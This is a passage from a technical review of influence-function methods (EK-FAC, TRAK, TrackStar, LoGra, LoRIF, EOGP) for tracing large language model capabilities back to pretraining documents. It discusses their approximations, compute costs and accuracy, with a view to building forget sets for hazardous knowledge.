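Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation for the linear equations, which are an exception among the reasoning tasks. Format also affected the slope questions. In the 35B model, two questions whose worked answers differed only in the numbers had a correlation of 0.89. In the 7B model, a pair with the same method but different line breaks had a correlation of only 0.55. An average over such questions therefore reflects both the procedure and the usual way of writing it out.

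The top-ranked documents are consistent with this. A document with code or equations for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the 7B model and for all 20 in the 35B model. Many of these were the same documents, as Ruis and colleagues found only 7 different ones with code for the calculation and 13 with equations. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) likewise found that code examples helped a fine-tuned model with maths, although most of the best examples came from maths data.

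Retraining in a much smaller setting supports the importance of procedures. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with 152 million parameters failed to learn two-step arithmetic when the worked examples were removed from its training data, though those examples also shared the test's format. Rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over from one training run to another.

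Answers were common among the top-ranked documents only for factual questions. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for each question, the top 0.01% of the sample, and found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model. For reasoning questions, they found it only twice for the 7B model and never for the 35B model. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained the result of at least one step. The sample was only part of the pretraining data, though, and more influential documents could lie outside it.

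Influence was also spread over many documents. Among the top 500, it fell with rank roughly as a power law. The exponent was about −0.36 for reasoning questions that the models answered correctly, and −0.34 (7B) or −0.32 (35B) for the corresponding factual questions. Influence on reasoning was therefore slightly more concentrated in relative terms, although individual documents usually influenced reasoning less per unit of information in the answer. Noise may account for some of the difference, since the highest-ranked document for the slope question with the steepest curve in the 35B model was a page about a lunar eclipse. Even at −0.36, the 500th document has about a tenth of the influence of the first, and the top 5% of positively influential documents held roughly 20% of all positive influence. A short list therefore contains only a small part of the estimated influence, which is a problem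 for anyone who wants a small forget set.

The correlations show how well an average can represent its prompts. If the scores for each of $n$ prompts have the same variance and the average correlation between two prompts is $r$, the correlation between the capability score and the scores for a single prompt is, on average,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n} + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right) r}$$

This gives 0.59 for the 7B model's 20 slope questions and 0.29 for its 40 factual questions. Adding prompts doesn't help, because it lowers the value toward $\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.57 for slopes and 0.24 for facts. A larger sample makes the mean more precise, but the mean of unrelated rankings still predicts any one of them poorly.

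Suppose 1,000 prompts each test a different fact. A document that teaches one of these facts, and scores 1 on that prompt and 0 on the others, has a capability score of 0.001. A page of quiz questions that scores 0.002 on every prompt ranks above it, even if it teaches none of the facts. This is a concern for WMDP, which mostly tests factual knowledge. An averaged WMDP query may well retrieve general virology texts and exam material but miss the one paper that supplies a specific hazardous detail.

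A developer can check for this before scoring the whole corpus by scoring a random sample of, say, 10,000 documents separately for each prompt. If the scores are strongly correlated across prompts, one average is enough. If they form clusters, the developer can average within each cluster and then take the maximum across clusters, as *LESS* does with subjects. A document may contribute to more than one cluster. *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025), which applies influence to vision-language models, assigns a training example to every capability on which its influence is close to its highest. If all the correlations are near zero, the prompts test separate facts, and the developer needs a ranking for each.

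The check has to use the model being studied. On 36 prompts that the 7B and 35B models shared, the correlation between their document scores averaged 0.02 and never exceeded 0.19. A forget set computed on the 7B model would therefore contain largely different documents from one computed on the 35B model. Data selected with a small model can still be useful for training a larger one, as both DSDM and *LESS* found.

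## Approximating curvature in billion-parameter models with EK-FAC

To turn an averaged query gradient into capability scores, a developer has to multiply it by the inverse Hessian. The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter, so for a billion-parameter model it is too large to store, let alone invert. A common substitute, eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices and a corrected set of eigenvalues.

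### Why the inverse Hessian is the obstacle

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, an ordinary size in a model with several billion parameters, has 67 million weights. The Hessian block for these weights alone has about 4.5 quadrillion entries, which take up 18 petabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take about 3 × 10²³ operations, because the work grows with the cube of the number of rows. That is roughly seven times the compute needed to pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

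The developer needs only the product of the inverse and the query gradient. Earlier work approximated this product with an iterative algorithm named LiSSA. Each step multiplies a trial answer by the curvature matrix, without writing the matrix out, and uses the result to improve the answer. Grosse and colleagues point out that a step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps, and every new query needs its own run. EK-FAC does the heavy computation once per model, after which each query needs only a few matrix multiplications.

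### Reducing a layer's curvature to two matrices

EK-FAC starts by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top} H_y J\big]$$

where $J$ describes how the model's outputs change with the parameters, and $H_y$ describes how the loss curves as the outputs change. The replacement assumes that the outputs respond linearly to small changes in the parameters, so that all the curvature comes from the loss. In a model that has not finished training, the true Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, and the influence formula makes little sense there. The Gauss-Newton matrix never has negative curvature.

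For a language model, $G$ also equals the average of $g g^{\top}$, where $g$ is a gradient computed on tokens sampled from the model's predictions. To estimate it, a developer runs real documents through the model, samples a next token at each position from the model's probabilities, and computes the gradient for the sampled tokens. Using the actual next tokens would give a different matrix with less favourable properties.

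The next step sets all curvature between layers to zero, which assumes that gradients in different layers are uncorrelated. The developer can then invert each layer's block separately, and a document's influence score becomes a sum of one contribution per layer. But the block for the example layer still has 4.5 quadrillion entries.

The structure of a layer's gradient makes it possible to shrink this block. Let $a$ be the activations that enter the layer at one token, and $\delta$ the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient of the weights is the outer product $\delta a^{\top}$, so each weight's gradient is the activation at its input times the gradient at its output. This is exact for a single token, and a document's gradient is the sum over its tokens. EK-FAC uses a sample of documents to estimate the (uncentred) covariance matrices of the two vectors:

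$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[\delta \delta^{\top}], \qquad G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $A$ by every entry of $S$. In the example layer, the two matrices together have 285 million entries, and these products fill the whole block. Approximating the block this way assumes that the activations are independent of the output gradients. When estimating $A$ and $S$, EK-FAC also treats the tokens in a document as independent of each other.

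Activations and gradients can be far from independent for weights that matter only for a rare subject. Suppose a weight's input activation $a$ and output gradient $\delta$ are both 1 on the 1% of tokens that concern viruses, and both 0 elsewhere. Its true curvature is the average of $a^2\delta^2$, which is 0.01. Multiplying the separate averages of $a^2$ and $\delta^2$ gives 0.0001. Dividing by 0.0001 instead of 0.01 when computing an influence score would exaggerate the weight's contribution a hundredfold.

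### Correcting the eigenvalues and applying the inverse

An approximation that stops at $A \otimes S$ is known as K-FAC, and EK-FAC adds a correction to it. The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are its principal directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. Every eigenvector of $A$ combines with every eigenvector of $S$ to give a direction for the whole layer. In K-FAC, the curvature along that direction is the product of the two separate eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the direction but measures the curvature from data:

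$$\Lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_S^{\top} D\, Q_A)_{ij}^2\big]$$

The columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ are the eigenvectors, and $D$ is the layer's gradient on a document with sampled tokens. In the virus example, which has only one weight, this restores the correct value of 0.01.

The correction also removes part of the error from treating tokens as independent. If a document has 512 tokens, its curvature along a direction would be 512 times that of one token if the token gradients were unrelated, and 512² times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the gradients may be closer to unrelated along directions related to grammar, while they stay correlated over long stretches along directions related to the document's topic. Because $D$ is the gradient of the whole document, the refitted eigenvalues reflect how correlated the token gradients are along each direction.

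The refit can't change the directions themselves. EK-FAC assumes that each of a layer's true principal directions combines one eigenvector of $A$ with one of $S$. If this is wrong, EK-FAC omits the curvature that links different combinations.

The developer then adds a damping constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. The formula divides by the curvature, so without damping, directions with almost no curvature would dominate the scores. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue in each layer. If the mean is 1, two directions with curvatures of 0.001 and 0.0001 are multiplied by 9.9 and 10.0 instead of 1,000 and 10,000. By using damping, the developer assumes that differences among very flat directions are mostly unreliable.

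Applying the approximate inverse to the layer's query gradient, arranged as a matrix $V$, means rotating $V$ into the eigenvector directions, dividing each entry by its damped curvature, and rotating back.

$$\tilde V = Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^{\top} V Q_A}{\Lambda + \lambda}\right] Q_A^{\top}$$

The division is entry by entry. A document's influence score is the dot product of $\tilde V$ with the document's gradient, summed over all layers. Computing that gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model on the document's actual tokens.

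The developer has to store 352 million numbers for the example layer, 285 million for the eigenvectors and 67 million for the eigenvalues. This is 5.25 times the number of weights. Ruis and colleagues estimated more than 300 billion such numbers from 100,000 documents, but computing the document gradients was still the bottleneck.

### The first application to large language models

Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this use of EK-FAC in 2023. They applied it to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, whereas earlier work on influence estimates had reached 300 million. For the largest models, they saved memory by splitting each layer's curvature into further independent blocks.

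They covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the embeddings and the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, partly because earlier research had located factual knowledge in the MLP layers. This restriction may matter little for a query about recall, but it could matter more for an ability that depends on combining information across a text. Ruis and colleagues used the same restriction and note that some forms of reasoning take place in attention heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends EK-FAC to these heads. It fits the query and key matrices, which together determine which tokens a head reads from, as a single block to preserve the correlations between them.

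To validate EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues optimised the trained model further to fit one document better or worse while staying close to its current state, rather than retraining it without that document. Damped influence functions estimate the effect of this further optimisation. They then measured the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of 500 training examples. The tests covered small regression and image datasets and five queries to the 810-million-parameter language model.

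In every test, EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and better than a plain dot product of gradients, which leaves out the curvature. It was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA across several queries. For the language model, the documents ranked highest by the plain dot product had no noticeable relation to the query. These results show that EK-FAC computes the damped influence well, but not that removing the top-ranked documents would have the predicted effect. In a 2026 test by Quirke and colleagues on GPT-2, a small language model, the LDS of EK-FAC was only 0.26.

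### Preselecting the candidate documents

Computing a gradient for every document in the corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the search. In one, they used TF-IDF, a keyword-matching formula that gives more weight to rare words, to pick 10,000 candidate sequences for each query, and computed influence only for those.

Keyword preselection reduces the computation needed for the search but biases it towards documents that share words with the query. The bias probably gets worse with model size. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences typically shared short runs of words with the query, while for the 52-billion-parameter model they were often related only by theme. Preselection also defeats much of the purpose of an influence-based forget set, since the documents that a keyword filter would miss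 never receive a score.

The other way was to score a large unfiltered sample. Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million sequences would include ten as influential as the top ten from the keyword search. They scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, for most of their later experiments. This was only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed more influential sequences. A sample is enough to study which kinds of text matter, but a forget set also has to include the influential documents outside the sample.

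The top of the raw rankings also included some sequences that got almost all their influence from a few tokens and often looked irrelevant to the query. Grosse and colleagues marked these as spurious and left them out of most of their examples, but they could not say whether the cause was an error in the algorithm or a real effect. A developer who takes a forget set directly from the ranking would remove these sequences along with the relevant ones.

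A common remedy is to divide each score by the size of the document's gradient, so that documents with unusually large gradients don't dominate the top of the ranking. Ruis and colleagues did this before reading their top documents, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, does it with a norm based on EK-FAC. The divided score measures how well a document's gradient lines up with the query and no longer estimates the effect of removing the document. A document with a large gradient may in fact have changed the model a lot, so it makes sense to compare the rankings with and without this division before choosing what to remove.

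### Why memory limits the number of queries

A query gradient has one number for each parameter it covers. At two bytes per number, a gradient covering all of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and 80 of them take 1.1 terabytes. Storing the gradients of 5 million documents instead would take 70 petabytes. Grosse and colleagues add that reading gradients back from disk is slower than recomputing them. All the query gradients therefore have to stay in memory during a single pass over the documents.

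Compressing the query gradients lets more of them fit in memory. The gradient of one layer is a sum of one outer product per token, so for a short question its rank is at most the number of tokens. A low-rank matrix can be stored as two thin matrices, which take much less space. This limit on the rank no longer holds after applying the EK-FAC inverse, but Grosse and colleagues found that keeping only rank 32 hardly changed the scores. In the example layer, this stores 655,360 numbers instead of 67 million, and it let them hold hundreds of queries in memory. Ruis and colleagues used a faster, approximate version of the same compression and could hold at most about 80 queries.

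Averaging the query gradients removes the limit. The developer can compute them one at a time, add each to a running total, and then apply the EK-FAC inverse once. Only the total and the current gradient have to be in memory during the summation.

However, an averaged gradient doesn't compress as easily as the gradient of a single question. Its rank can be as high as the total number of tokens in all the prompts, and the 868 robust WMDP questions have enough tokens to reach the example layer's maximum of 4,096. The finding about rank 32 came from single queries and may not hold for averages. A developer can avoid compression by storing the average in full. Even ten group averages, which show how much the scores vary across prompts, would take only 140 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

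### Which approximations cost the most

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much each approximation reduces attribution accuracy. They used 1,617 images of handwritten digits to train networks small enough that the exact Hessian could be computed, and retrained about 5,000 times per setting to calculate the LDS. More accurate curvature consistently gave better scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by an approximation with a separate block for each layer, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

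This table shows each step's share of the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC for an eight-layer network. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the negative number means LDS rose slightly at that step.

| Approximation | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Layers treated as independent | 13% | 26% | 47% |
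| Kronecker directions within each layer | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| No eigenvalue correction | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Early in training, most of the loss came from the Gauss-Newton step, which all the practical methods share. Later, it came mainly from treating layers as independent and from leaving out the eigenvalue correction. The differences between methods shrank as training converged and grew with the number of layers. Large language models have dozens of layers, so the independence assumption is a particular concern, but it's hard to say which of these training stages pretraining resembles. Hong and colleagues warn that the ordering of methods may not transfer to transformers.

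The evidence from language models is less favourable to the eigenvalue correction. Sindlinger and colleagues found that it didn't clearly improve attribution in their small models, and it requires another pass over the training data, so they used plain K-FAC. Their result doesn't directly contradict the LDS measurements, because they compressed the gradients and judged methods by whether the top-ranked sentences contained the relevant fact or grammar.

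*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) simplifies further to save memory, keeping only the smaller of the two covariance matrices, the one on the side of the model's hidden dimension. In the example layer, this leaves 17 million of the 285 million entries but ignores all the curvature on the other side.

### Using EK-FAC as a starting point

Spending more compute on EK-FAC doesn't remove its assumptions, whereas an iterative method gets closer to the exact answer with every step. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two in an algorithm named ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC answer and repeats the update

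$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,(\hat G + \lambda I)^{-1}\big[\nabla L(q) - (G+\lambda I)\,x_k\big]$$

Here $\hat G$ is the EK-FAC approximation, $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix estimated on a fresh batch of documents, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The bracket is zero if $x_k$ is exact. Otherwise it contains the remaining error, which EK-FAC converts into a correction. With enough steps, the result no longer depends on treating layers as independent or on the Kronecker structure, but it still depends on the Gauss-Newton replacement and the damping.

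ASTRA took 200 to 300 steps in the main experiments, while iteration without EK-FAC can take thousands. It improved the LDS in almost every setting. With a single model, it reached about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores from several training runs often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on an image classifier with convolutional layers, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6. Language models should gain less, because EK-FAC needs assumptions for convolutional layers that it doesn't need for the MLP layers of a transformer.

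The only language model in these experiments was GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 sequences of Wikipedia text. The 300 steps used 16 sequences each, so they processed about as much text as one pass through the training set. ASTRA needs a separate run for each query, but a capability score would add little computation because an averaged query needs only one run. Even with batches of 256, 300 steps would process 76,800 sequences, compared with the 5 million documents that Ruis and colleagues scored. ASTRA doesn't reduce the computation needed for those documents' gradients. It also doesn't reduce the randomness of training, which appeared to be the main limit in one image experiment, where averaging over several training runs helped far more than a better inverse.

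Another experiment, on two image datasets, tested how much the flat directions matter. Restricting the solution to high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. In the full solution, the LDS kept rising after the high-curvature directions had settled, because the flatter ones were still improving. Stopping the iteration early has much the same effect as stronger damping, since both suppress the flat directions. The damping constant $\lambda$ can therefore change a ranking considerably, and a developer should check whether the same documents stay at the top when it is several times smaller or larger.

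## Compressing gradients into a searchable index with TRAK and its successors

EK-FAC makes the curvature correction practical to compute, but the document gradients are still too large to store. A developer who has scored a corpus for virology and then wants to trace hacking skills has to compute every document's gradient again. With a gradient index, the developer computes each gradient once, compresses it to a few thousand numbers and stores the result, so later queries only have to search the stored numbers. The compression adds some error to every score.

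### How TRAK scores a document

Park and colleagues designed TRAK for classifiers and then extended it to language models. It has four main steps:

1. Linearise the trained model. Close to the final parameters, the model's output changes roughly in proportion to any small change in the parameters, and the gradient gives the rate. TRAK replaces the model with this straight-line approximation. As the output it uses the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns training into logistic regression with the gradients as inputs. Statisticians have had a good leave-one-out formula for logistic regression since 1981.
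2. Project the gradients. Multiplying a gradient by a matrix of random numbers shortens it from millions of entries to a few thousand (1,000 to 20,000 in their experiments).
3. Correct for correlations between the projected gradients, which plays the part of dividing by the Hessian.
4. Repeat the first three steps on several models, each trained on a different random half of the data, and average the results.

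For a single model, the score of document $m$ on query $q$ is

$$\tau(m,q) = \phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(m)\,(1-p_m)$$

where $\phi$ is a projected gradient, $\Phi$ stacks the projected gradients of all the documents, and $p_m$ is the probability the model gives to the document's correct answer. The correlation matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ shows how strongly each pair of projected coordinates varies together across the corpus. With 4,000 coordinates it has 16 million entries, so inverting it is easy. The factor $1-p_m$ gives less weight to documents that the model already predicts well.

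On a two-class image task, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.499. The score fell to 0.391 without the factor $1-p_m$ and to 0.056 without the correlation matrix.

### Why large models rule out the averaging step

Averaging over several models removes much of the noise from random differences between training runs. On the same image task, TRAK's LDS was 0.096 with one model and about 0.5 with 100.

Each extra model requires another training run and another pass to compute gradients. Training 100 large language models on half the corpus each would take as much compute as 50 full pretraining runs.

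Park and colleagues looked for substitutes that needed less compute. On a ten-class image dataset, 100 separately trained models gave an LDS of 0.355. Taking 100 checkpoints from ten training runs gave 0.350, and taking them from five runs gave 0.329. Five was the smallest number of runs in this comparison, but the developer of a large model usually has only one. TrackStar and the later methods below therefore use only the final model, so their scores also reflect random variation from a single training run.

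### What random projection preserves

Suppose the projection matrix has $k$ rows of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/k$. Each row turns two gradients $a$ and $b$ into two numbers whose product is $a \cdot b / k$ on average. Adding the products from all $k$ rows therefore gives $a \cdot b$ on average, and the rows' errors partly cancel.

For nearly unrelated gradients of length 1, each compressed to $k$ numbers, the standard error of the estimated dot product is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 for 4,096 numbers and 0.004 for 65,536. This error doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a few thousand numbers can replace a gradient with billions of entries.

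The same error distorts rankings more in a larger corpus. Suppose a relevant document has a true similarity of 0.07 to the query and every other document has a similarity of zero. With 4,096 numbers per gradient, the relevant document will usually rank first among 300 documents, because the highest-scoring irrelevant one scores about 0.045. Among 20 million documents, about 75 irrelevant ones will typically rank above it. With 65,536 numbers per gradient, it ranks first in both cases.

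Preserving dot products is also not enough to preserve influence scores, because these involve inverting a matrix. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, proved that without damping, a projection can preserve all the scores only if $k$ is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. In a large network, this rank is typically close to the number of training documents. With a damping constant $\lambda$, the required $k$ depends instead on the effective dimension

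$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the curvature along direction $j$. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is far above the damping constant and hardly at all if it is far below. For example, 1,000 directions with ten times the damping constant and a million directions with a thousandth of it give an effective dimension of about 1,900, although the rank is over a million.

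Stronger damping therefore makes compression safer, but it also suppresses the flat directions that improved the scores in the ASTRA experiments. A developer who changes the projection size should retune the damping.

Projection adds another source of error for capability queries. Their prompts are usually not in the training data, so the query gradient may have components in directions that no training gradient shares. These components don't affect the exact score, but Hu and colleagues show that some of them affect the estimate after projection. This error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

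### How TrackStar changes the recipe

Chang and colleagues built TrackStar to search an entire pretraining corpus using one trained model. It processes documents and queries in the same way:

1. Divide each entry of the gradient by the square root of its average squared size during training (its second moment). The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, already keeps this estimate. Without the division, a few parameters with very large gradients would dominate. It has to come before the projection, which mixes the parameters together.
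2. Project from two sides. For the 8-billion-parameter model, TrackStar joins the gradient matrices of every four consecutive layers, keeping attention and MLP layers separate. This gives 16 matrices. Multiplying each one by a random matrix on the left and another on the right shrinks it to 64 × 64, for a total of 65,536 numbers.
3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is a correlation matrix like TRAK's but mixed with one computed from the evaluation prompts.
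4. Divide the result by its length, so that every document and query has length 1.

The influence score is the dot product of the two results, which is their cosine similarity. TrackStar includes every layer except the token embeddings, whereas Grosse and colleagues covered only the MLP layers.

The mixed matrix is

$$R = w R_{\text{eval}} + (1-w) R_{\text{train}}$$

where $R_{\text{train}}$ comes from the training documents and $R_{\text{eval}}$ from the prompts. Directions that are strong in many prompts, such as those for a shared question template, then count for less. Chang and colleagues set $w$ to 0.90 for single sentences and 0.99 for web passages, so that the mixture reduces the weight of roughly 1,000 of the 65,536 directions.

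When the queries represent a skill, this step could suppress what the developer wants to trace, because the queries share the skill as well as a template. Questions about separate facts may share little more than the template. It is safer to compute $R_{\text{eval}}$ from control prompts that have the same format but don't require the skill. Chang and colleagues point out that any set of examples can define what to discount, and they left the mixture out for their own arithmetic and story-writing queries.

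TrackStar's scores are linear in the final query vector, so a developer can still average the prompts' vectors before scoring. Changing $R$ also changes the length of each document's vector, so the developer has to go through the index again but doesn't have to compute new gradients.

### Which corrections matter

Chang and colleagues tested each part of the method on their 5,415 facts, using a pool of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. The table shows the tail-patch score and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of sentences that state the fact.

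| Method (8-billion-parameter model) | MRR | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Dot product of projected gradients | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Cosine similarity of projected gradients | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Cosine with optimiser correction | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Cosine with correlation matrix | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| Cosine with both | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar (both, with the mixed matrix) | 0.365 | +0.90% |

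Dividing each gradient by its length brought the largest gain. The optimiser correction and the correlation matrix both approximate the Hessian, which is probably why using both was little better than using one. The mixed matrix clearly improved the MRR but hardly changed the tail-patch score. Building a forget set depends more on measuring influence than on finding sentences that state a fact, so a developer loses little by leaving out the mixed matrix.

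Length matters even more for web text. When Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages of C4, the dot product with the optimiser correction had an MRR of 0.003, because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients filled the top ranks. Cosine similarity raised the MRR to 0.252, and the full method reached 0.338. But like normalised EK-FAC scores, cosine similarity doesn't estimate the effect of removing a document.

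The number of values stored per document also limits accuracy. For models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, results had begun to level off at 65,536 values. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they were still improving at that size, but the C4 index already took up 87 terabytes. Chang and colleagues suggest that facts need many stored values because they involve so many different entities, and that other tasks may need fewer.

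### Why TRAK's earlier result did not carry over

An MRR of 0.001 is surprising because Park and colleagues had reported 0.42 for TRAK on a similar fact-tracing task, using a model with 300 million parameters. Their test ranked the sentences stating a fact against only 300 other sentences, called distractors. Chang and colleagues repeated this small test and got 0.401.

Part of the drop comes from the size of the pool. If a sentence scores higher than 99.9% of the irrelevant ones, it will usually rank first among 300 distractors. Among 19.6 million sentences, about 19,600 will rank above it.

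Pool size can explain only part of the failure, because a plain dot product reached 0.064 on the same large pool. Chang and colleagues trace most of the remaining failure to the way TRAK handles documents with many tokens. The gradient of the log-odds is $1/(1-p)$ times as large as the gradient of the log-probability, so the gradient for a token predicted with 99% confidence is scaled up a hundredfold. The factor $1-p_m$ is meant to cancel this, and it does so exactly in classification, where each example has one answer. For a longer text, TRAK uses one average probability for all the tokens, and the resulting factor was always between 0.6 and 1. The tokens predicted most confidently therefore kept their inflated weight, even though training on them teaches the model very little.

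In a separate test, applying the factor to whole sentences instead of individual tokens lowered the MRR from 0.122 to 0.001. When Chang and colleagues applied it to each token, the log-odds worked about as well as the ordinary loss. TRAK also doesn't divide by length, which worsened its results on the large pool. Because a method that does well on a few hundred candidates can be useless on millions, a developer should test an index on a pool close in size to the real corpus.

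### LoGra: projecting without the full gradient

Ordinary random projection would need a 128-terabyte random matrix to compress the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, reduced this to about 1 gigabyte with a method named LoGra.

LoGra shortens each token's output gradient $\delta_t$ and input activations $a_t$ separately, multiplies them and adds up the results:

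$$\sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\,\delta_t)(P_{\text{in}}\,a_t)^{\top}$$

The result is the same as projecting the finished gradient from both sides, as TrackStar does, but the full gradient never has to be held in memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, shrinking the gradient to 64 × 64 takes two random matrices with 1.3 million entries in total, compared with 275 billion entries for a single matrix.

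Two-sided projection can be less accurate than ordinary projection to the same size. If two tokens have identical activations but orthogonal output gradients, the true dot product of their gradients is zero. Their projections differ only in the 64 numbers on the output side, so the standard error is about 0.13 for vectors of length 1, compared with 0.016 for an ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers. Summing over many tokens and layers reduces the error but doesn't always remove it.

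Choe and colleagues used LoGra to build a 3.5-terabyte index of 1 billion tokens of web text for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In retraining tests on small models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than TRAK on the image datasets where they compared the two.

### LoRIF: storing less of each gradient

Once an index exists, most of the search time goes into reading it. In the GPT-2 experiments in *LoRIF* (2026), loading the stored gradients took 96% of LoGra's search time. A larger projection makes the scores more accurate but also makes the index slower to read. LoRIF reduces the size of the index and the memory needed for the curvature correction.

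LoRIF shrinks the index by approximating each projected gradient matrix with a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row, and storing only those two vectors. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which uses LoRIF to trace a loss of safety back to training data, reduces a 32 × 32 matrix this way from 1,024 numbers per layer to 64.

In OLMo-3-7B, the rank-one version kept only 31% to 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients. But for the same storage, an approximate copy of a large projection gave better scores than an exact copy of a small one. For a forget set, the approximation may keep the gradient of a document's main subject and lose that of one relevant paragraph. A developer can check this by splitting long documents into passages and indexing each one separately.

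LoRIF estimates curvature from the $r$ directions in which the training gradients vary most, and uses only the damping constant for all the others. In the large-model tests, $r$ was 256 or 512 per layer. Storing these directions takes far less memory than storing a full correlation matrix, which would be too large for the biggest projections.

The largest tests used OLMo-3-7B with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples and the open model Apertus-70B with 3.8 million. The tail-patch scores below come from one training step on all the top examples together, so they aren't comparable with TrackStar's.

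| Model | Method | Index size | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.55% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, smaller index | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.50% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, larger index | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, smaller index | 334 GiB | 223 s | 0.26% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, larger index | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.39% |

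LoRIF used up to 20 times less storage than LoGra, although the smallest index had a slightly lower tail-patch score on OLMo-3-7B. LoRIF doesn't make the index much faster to build. For Apertus-70B, preparing either kind of index took 180 to 200 hours on two GPUs, nearly all of it spent computing gradients. *LoRIF* lists this as a limitation and leaves validation at pretraining scale to future work. Pretraining documents are far more numerous and varied than fine-tuning examples, so the same compression may work less well on them.

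### Choosing which numbers to keep

Random projection treats all directions alike. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) proves which linear compression minimizes the worst-case error when the queries are not yet known. This method rescales the gradients by the curvature, then stores their coordinates along the directions in which they vary most.

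Finding these directions exactly takes too much compute for a large model. The method, EOGP, first uses EK-FAC to choose a smaller set of directions, then looks for the best combinations within that set. It stores only the sign of each coordinate, plus one average size per layer matrix. For example, the coordinates 0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.5 become plus, minus, plus and minus with a size of 0.5. Each sign takes one bit instead of the usual 16, so the same space holds about 16 times as many coordinates. The query keeps full precision.

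On GPT-2, EOGP predicted retraining results better than LoGra and LoRIF while using a sixteenth as much storage per example. On fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it used less than 16 kilobytes per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. The tests on the larger models measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC scores, so they show that compression loses little, but not that the scores are right.

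### When an index is worth building

An index is worth building when a developer wants to trace many capabilities, especially if some of the queries won't be known until later. Choe and colleagues estimated that scoring 1 billion tokens against 256 queries with EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU hours, because their set-up had to recompute every document gradient for each batch of four queries. At the speeds they report, building a LoGra index takes about 59 GPU hours, and searching it for all 256 queries takes less than two.

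Averaging the queries removes most of this advantage. A single capability needs only one pass over the documents, which would take about 180 GPU hours with the same EK-FAC set-up, plus the time to fit the curvature. This takes more compute than building an index, but it doesn't require storing document gradients and it avoids the compression error. In *LoRIF*'s GPT-2 tests, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.39, compared with 0.34 for LoRIF's most accurate index. An index that stored the projected gradients without the low-rank compression nearly matched EK-FAC, but it needed 2,298 GiB for about 233,000 training sequences.

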